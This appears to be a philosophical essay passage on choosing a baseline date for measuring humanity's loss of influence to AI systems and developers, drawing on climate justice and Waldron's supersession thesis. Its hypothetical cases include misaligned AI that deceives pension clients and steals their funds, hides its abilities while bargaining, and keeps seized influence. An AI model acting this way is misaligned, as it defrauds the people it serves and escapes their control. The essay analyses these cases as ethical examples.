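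Influence held by a misaligned AI could still have some value, since such a system need not be a paperclip maximizer. If it were worth half as much as influence held by humans, losing ten percentage points to misaligned AI would be equivalent to humanity losing five. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and it presumably varies between systems. This uncertainty favours keeping influence with humans for now, because they can still hand it over after learning more, while a system that already has it may refuse to give it back.

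### Stolen points and earned points

Suppose two misaligned systems each hold five of the ten points. The first managed pension funds, pretended to serve its clients and moved their money into accounts that it controlled. The second told a group of hospitals that it wanted computing power for its own purposes, developed a drug for them and received the agreed payment. Measured against the early baseline, each system reduced humanity's share by the same amount. If both gained their points before deployment, the deployment baseline protects both holdings, including the stolen one. If an AI can own property, Nozick's principles require the first system to return what it took but let the second keep what it earned.

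An agreement that both sides honour can still be unfair. The second system might have developed the drug in an afternoon while letting the hospitals believe it would take years. Sellers don't usually have to reveal their costs, but lying about them would be closer to fraud. Mohseni's result on hidden ability suggests that many bargains with capable AI could involve this kind of concealment. The hospitals might also have signed only because the AI could have ruined them if they refused. And they could give away only what was theirs, so a contract promising the system a say in public health policy would not bind the public.

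People nevertheless have a practical reason to honour fair agreements with misaligned systems. If they took back the second system's five points to restore an early baseline of 100%, other systems would have less reason to deal openly with them. Recovering the first system's five points would not have this effect.

The mistaken gifts that worried Christiano are harder to classify. The AI may not have lied to the givers, and they may have expected nothing in return. Courts seldom undo a gift just because the giver regrets it, but they sometimes undo one if she could not understand what she was giving away. If hardly anyone can tell what an AI system will do with its resources, that exception might cover much of the influence people give to AI systems.

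## Whether any date is non-arbitrary

A developer or an AI system that has to give up influence will probably object that the reference date is arbitrary. The objection could mean any of three things.

- **Groundless:** no reason favours the date over other dates.
- **Fragile:** moving the date slightly changes the verdict a great deal.
- **Open to control:** someone with a stake in the result can influence the date.

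A date can have one of these faults without the others. Finishing first is a good reason for winning a race, but the result of a close race is fragile, since a finish line one metre further on might have produced a different winner. Some courts divide a couple's property as it stood on the day they separated. There is a good reason for that date, but a spouse who expects a bonus can avoid sharing it by moving out the week before it is paid.

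| | Does a reason favour it? | Does a small shift matter? | Can an interested party control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early baseline, humanity's total | Yes, AI held nothing | No | Hardly |
| Early baseline, shares among people | Only a weak one | Usually a little | Yes, by arguing for a convenient year |
| Deployment baseline | Yes, deployment is a decision | Yes, 99% or 86% in the late-alignment example | Yes, developers decide when to deploy |
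| Rolling baseline | Not for any particular length of period | Yes, a month instead of a year lets losses build up much faster | Yes, every gain enters the next baseline |

Climate negotiators face a similar problem in choosing the year from which to count emissions. According to the Center for Global Development's *Emissions Myth-Buster*, the 23 developed countries with a formal duty to provide climate finance produced 37% to 41% of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, but 30% to 34% of those since 1990. Moving the start by 140 years changes their share by about seven percentage points. In the example where aligned AI arrives a year late, humanity's share falls by 13 points in 12 months. The comparison is a little unfair, since a share of a running total is steadier than a share measured on a single day. So how much the choice of date matters depends mostly on how fast shares are changing.

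The definition of a group can matter more than the date. Adding Russia, Turkey and the rest of Europe to the 23 countries raises their share since 1850 to just over half. In the three-group example, the public has lost 39 points since the early date, but the loss is only 10 points if the public and developers are counted as one group.

A past date stops people from changing the facts but not from lobbying for the year that suits them. Liu and Zhang (2024), in *The Start Matters*, report that Brazil, South Africa, India and China stress historical responsibility in climate talks, and that the European Union's approach neglects it. *Quantifying national responsibility for climate breakdown* (2020) criticises the use of 1960 and 1990 as base years because rich countries had already emitted a great deal by then and poor countries very little.

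### An argument against every date

Someone could argue that no reference date will ever escape the charge.

1. Shares of influence change all the time.
2. No moment has moral authority in itself.
3. So picking one moment privileges whoever was ahead at that moment.
4. So every reference date is arbitrary.

The shares of influence held by particular people, companies and countries change over time, but humanity's share as a whole stayed at 100% until AI systems began to hold influence of their own.

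Line 2 is true but proves less than it seems to. A reference date can matter because of something that happened on it or had not yet happened. A court that values a stolen watch as of the day of the theft, for example, uses that day because the owner lost the watch then, not because the day itself has any authority.

Line 3 is more troublesome. Freezing shares among people clearly favours those who were rich on the chosen date. Fixing humanity's share at 100% seems fairer because no other group was there to hold less, but AI systems held nothing then only because they did not exist. To someone who thinks that some AI systems deserve a share, the date will seem about as neutral as one that fixed land ownership the day before immigrants arrived. Defenders of the early baseline therefore need a separate reason to keep influence in human hands, such as that people can still hand it over later.

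Even if line 3 is true, line 4 follows only if every rule that favours someone is arbitrary. That can't be right, because every rule favours someone. Equal shares, for example, favour whoever would otherwise have had less.

### As arbitrary as a voting age

A defender might reply that a date can be partly conventional and still be reasonable. In *What Should the Voting Age Be?*, Nelkin argues that age is a defensible test for voting because it stands in for a set of mental capacities, including the capacity to act on one's judgments. She thinks 16 is a good proxy on current evidence. A person's judgment doesn't suddenly change on her sixteenth birthday, so an age of 16 and one month would work as well, though an age of 5 or 40 would not.

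An American court made the same point in 1972, when *Gaunt Ex Rel. Gaunt v. Brown* quoted an earlier opinion that no state could show a compelling interest in one voting age over another, although every state has a legitimate interest in having a voting age. However, Hinze (2023) argues in *Democracy, Epistocracy, and the Voting Age* that unequal voting rights need a justification that all qualified points of view can accept, which makes a voting age harder to justify than people commonly assume.

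The comparison helps the defender of a reference date, but the cases differ in two important ways. Someone who turns 16 the day after an election can vote in the next one, whereas a reference date for influence might bind people permanently. A developer can also change the date of a launch, which a voter can't do with her birthday.

A convention does little harm if every date in the defensible range gives nearly the same share:

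(highest share in the range) − (lowest share in the range) ≤ tolerated error.

Suppose a critic tolerates an error of one percentage point. If shares drift by a point every 20 years, she can pick any date in a 20-year range. If misaligned AI is gaining three points a month, the range shrinks to about ten days. An imprecise date is therefore acceptable for fixing humanity's total share early on, but not for fixing it at deployment in the middle of a rapid shift.

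### Before anyone gained from AI

One date with a reason behind it is the last day before anyone gained influence through AI, but that day is hard to identify. Banks and advertisers have used machine learning for decades, so it might fall in the 1990s or earlier. People can also profit from AI that does not exist yet. If investors bid up a chip company's shares because they expect powerful AI in ten years, the company's owners have already gained.

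None of this affects humanity's total share, but it can affect how that share is divided among people. The date is also a proxy, like the voting age. A critic who chooses it wants to exclude gains from AI, but the date also excludes everything else people gained afterwards, such as a farmer's profit from a good harvest.

The date when aligned AI catches up with its rivals also has a reason behind it, but that reason supports a forecast rather than a claim about which date should be used. With this date, humanity's baseline share also falls the longer developers take to catch up.

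### What people knew, and when

Another candidate is the date when the risks became widely known. In the climate debate, many people think it unfair to hold anyone liable for harm they could not have foreseen. *Historical Emissions* (Butt 2016) quotes Derek Bell's principle that someone who is excusably ignorant of the consequences of her actions should not be liable for their costs. On this principle, emissions count from the date when ignorance stopped being excusable.

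Philosophers have proposed very different dates. Butt mentions 1840, 1896, 1967, 1990 and 1995. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius published a paper on how carbonic acid in the air affects temperature, and in 1990 the United Nations climate panel issued its first report. Caney (2024) points out in *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past* that even if 1990 suits the general public, it is too late for some oil companies. The president of the American Petroleum Institute told its members in 1965 about a government report that warned of dangerous changes to the climate, and there is evidence that ExxonMobil and Total knew of the problem in the 1970s. Wündisch (2017) argues in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990* that individuals, unlike governments, may still be excusably ignorant well after 1990.

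Knowledge of AI risk is spread just as unevenly. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. OpenAI's founders acknowledged in 2015, when they announced the organisation, that AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who first used a chatbot that spring could plead ignorance far more easily than the people who built it. A rule that follows knowledge would need a separate date for each party, and a company might even try to postpone its own by not studying the dangers of its models. (Butt's principle has an answer to this, since negligent ignorance is no excuse.)

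Butt also argues that innocent ignorance does not always cancel a debt. If we are convinced that people would have acted the same way had they known the likely consequences, he thinks we can hold those suitably connected to them liable for the costs. He considers the objections that nobody can know what people would have done and that it makes no moral difference anyway. He replies to the first that we don't need certainty, and suggests a standard like the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence is better for AI developers than for Victorian factory owners, because developers have kept building more powerful models after warning the public about them. Developers might have behaved differently earlier, when they had fewer rivals.

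Legal responsibility for harm doesn't always require knowledge of the risk. Legal Planet's *Fair Compensation for Climate Damage* (2018) concludes that American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, supports holding companies responsible for emissions they could reasonably have avoided, at least from the time when the risk was clear. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, responsibility would go back to the start of the industrial age.

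The knowledge argument helps decide who should bear a loss, but a reference date is for measuring the loss, and its size is the same whether or not anyone saw it coming. If a misaligned system gained five points of influence before anyone understood the danger, humanity has still lost five points.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what place in society they will have. If people chose the date this way, interested parties would at least not control it.

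Suppose the three-group example has 1,000 people, 990 members of the public and ten developers, and the members of each group share its influence equally. The table gives each person's share of all influence.

| | Early date | Deployment | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.100% | 0.098% | 0.090% |
| Member of the public | 0.100% | 0.081% | 0.061% |
| Developer | 0.100% | 1.8% | 3% |

At the early date, the public's 99% is split among 990 people, so each member of the public and each developer has 0.1%. Someone who has an equal chance of being any of the thousand people, and wants the largest share on average, will slightly prefer the early date and won't care how developers and the public divide the total. Rawls expected people to be more cautious and to look at the worst position, which favors the early date more strongly.

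Both results depend on the example. Real shares before transformative AI are very unequal, so a cautious chooser who could pick any rule would reject every date in the historical record and ask for something closer to equality. The results also depend on who is behind the veil. If the chooser might turn out to be one of the misaligned AI systems, the shares of everyone she might be add up to 100% on every date, so her average share is the same whichever date she picks.

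### Waterholes in a drought

Any fixed date assumes that a loss of influence can still matter long after it happened. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) argues that changing circumstances can alter this, because an unjust act can produce a situation that is unjust at first but becomes just later.

1. Each group has its own waterhole, and there is enough water for everyone.
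2. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and refuses to share its own. This is unjust.
3. A drought dries up every waterhole in the area except G's.
4. Justice now requires G to share its water with F, as it would have if F had never invaded. So F's use of the waterhole is no longer unjust.

Waldron then considers a harder case, in which F could have moved to another waterhole in the west and is stranded only because it invaded. G must still share until F can practicably leave, because F's infant children did nothing wrong and many would die on the journey. Wrongdoers can therefore help create the circumstances that supersede their wrong.

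Waldron developed the thesis with New Zealand in mind. The British Crown acquired most of the South Island, 34 million acres, from the Ngai Tahu tribe for just over £14,750 and left them 35,000 acres. A tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. But the population has grown about twentyfold since 1840, and new farming methods and cities have transformed what the land can provide. He finds it incredible that justice still requires anything like what it required then. He accepts that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due, but opposes simply returning the old titles.

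Waldron's argument depends on changed circumstances, not on how much time has passed. A drought can change what justice requires within a year, but an injustice remains after a century if nothing relevant has changed. His thesis therefore doesn't support the rolling baseline, which disregards a theft after one period whether or not anything else has changed.

Supersession would also do little for a misaligned AI that stole its influence. Suppose the system that took its clients' pension money spends it on computers, and hospitals come to depend on them. Switching the computers off would harm patients who did nothing wrong, much as expelling F would harm its children. But that is a reason to keep the computers running, which a new owner could do. F's claim also rests on thirst, and a paperclip maximizer has no comparable need. (An AI whose welfare mattered might have a better case.)

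Under the thesis, people may have to share even influence they gained fairly when circumstances change. G owned its waterhole legitimately and still had to share it in the drought. If control of AI became the only way to affect the long-run future, developers might have to share that control even if they had earned all of it. Transformative AI could also change circumstances more than settlement changed New Zealand, so a defender of the early baseline has to explain why the division of influence in, say, 2020 should still hold after that change.

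An obvious objection to supersession is that it rewards anyone who can hold on to stolen goods for long enough. Waldron discusses this objection using Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which he considers unjust. He replies that people should still stop an unjust act or reverse it immediately, and that doing so may be more urgent because the injustice might later be superseded. But he refuses to reject the thesis merely to deter wrongdoers, because denying people what justice later requires, as a warning to others, would be like hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes. Even if he is right about justice, the incentive remains, and an AI that plans decades ahead could exploit it better than most human thieves.

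Patton replies in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that unjust holdings can become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that colonised Australia meets the conditions. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's remark that everything depends on which circumstances count as morally significant, and worries that Indigenous people's ideas of justice have little or no part in deciding which ones do. Those who gained influence through AI could have a similar advantage in deciding which changes count.

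*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* distinguishes a claim to get the stolen thing back from a claim to repair for the wrong. Changed circumstances can end only the first. The two claims differ a lot with land, because a court can leave a farm with its present owner and order a payment instead. They differ much less with flexible influence, which includes money. A developer that had to pay the public compensation worth five points of influence would more or less be giving the five points back. So if this distinction is sound, claims over old losses of influence may be harder to extinguish than claims over old losses of land.

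### Rules without a date

A counterfactual baseline compares the present with a present in which nobody built AI, so someone has to choose the date when the imagined world departs from the real one. A world without any AI research since the 1950s would differ from a world without the models released after 2022, and the developers' share might differ too. Butt also relies on a counterfactual, but only to decide whether people would have acted differently. A baseline needs a figure, and whoever builds the economic model has some control over it.

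Even people who favor equal shares disagree about how to treat the past. Many philosophers and campaigners want to divide the right to emit greenhouse gases equally among people, often because they see the atmosphere as common property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice*, some would subtract a country's earlier emissions from its quota, some would ignore them, and others would phase in equal shares gradually.

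The same choice arises for influence. If the farmer who sold some of her land to pay for a holiday receives a new equal share every year, she has little reason to save any of it. If critics instead subtract what she has already spent, they need a date from which to start counting.

One objection to equal shares of emissions is that people don't want emissions, only the heating, food and transport that come with them. This objection is weaker for influence, since people may want a say in the future for its own sake. Future generations are a bigger problem, because if a trillion people are still to be born and everyone is entitled to an equal share, the eight billion alive today get less than 1% between them. Voluntary sales also disturb any pattern of shares, as Nozick stressed, so someone would have to keep restoring it.

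### A floor that moves only by consent

A mixed rule could start from early shares and adjust them only for transfers that people understood and can still undo. A group's floor at time *t* would be

*s*(*E*) − (qualifying transfers out) + (qualifying transfers in),

where *E* is the early date. If someone takes a transfer back, both floors return to where they were.

In the three-group example, the public has lost 39 points since the early date. Suppose it lost them in the following ways.

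| What the public transferred | Points | Informed? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and investments, to developers | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent contracts, to developers | 8 | Yes | No |
| Influence gained by deception, to developers | 6 | No | No |
| Short leases of computers, to misaligned AI | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent sales, to misaligned AI | 4 | Yes | No |
| Stolen funds, to misaligned AI | 5 | No | No |

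Only the 15 points and the 1 point qualify, so the public's floor falls from 99% to 83%.

| | Floor | Now | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 83 | 60 | 23 |
| AI developers | 16 | 30 | −14 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Humanity (public and developers) | 99 | 90 | 9 |

Under the mixed rule, the public's shortfall is 23 points, compared with 39 under the early baseline, 20 under the deployment baseline and 1 under the rolling baseline. The mixed rule gives a result close to the deployment baseline's here, but it depends on how influence moved, not when.

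Twelve points of the 23-point shortfall come from permanent deals that the public understood. Because the rule requires reversibility, a farmer who knowingly sold her land for good would count as short of influence for the rest of her life. Dropping that requirement would reduce the shortfall to 11 points, but people could then permanently give up their influence over the future through a series of purchases.

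Transfers can also stop being reversible. If customers forget how to manage without a product, 10 of the 15 points might no longer qualify. The public's floor would then rise to 93% and its shortfall to 33 points, even if no influence was transferred that year. This would at least give developers a reason to make their products easy to leave. But even if any one customer can give up a product, a hundred million may not be able to do so at once.

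Whoever decides what counts as an informed transfer has much the same power as someone who picks a date. If nobody can really understand what they are handing to an AI system, no transfer qualifies and the rule is the same as the early baseline. If clicking to accept a page of terms is enough, far more transfers will qualify.

Growth in total influence causes a different problem. If the public's share fell to 60% only because developers and AI systems had created new influence, its floor would stay at 99%, so the public would have the largest possible shortfall even though it had given up nothing.

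The mixed rule still needs an early date, but the date matters less. Suppose critics choose a date a few years later, when developers already held 5% and the public 95%. If developers gained the four points in between through ordinary subscriptions, the public's floor is still 83%, because those points would have lowered it under the earlier date too. If developers gained them by deception, the later date leaves the deception uncorrected and lowers the floor to 79%.
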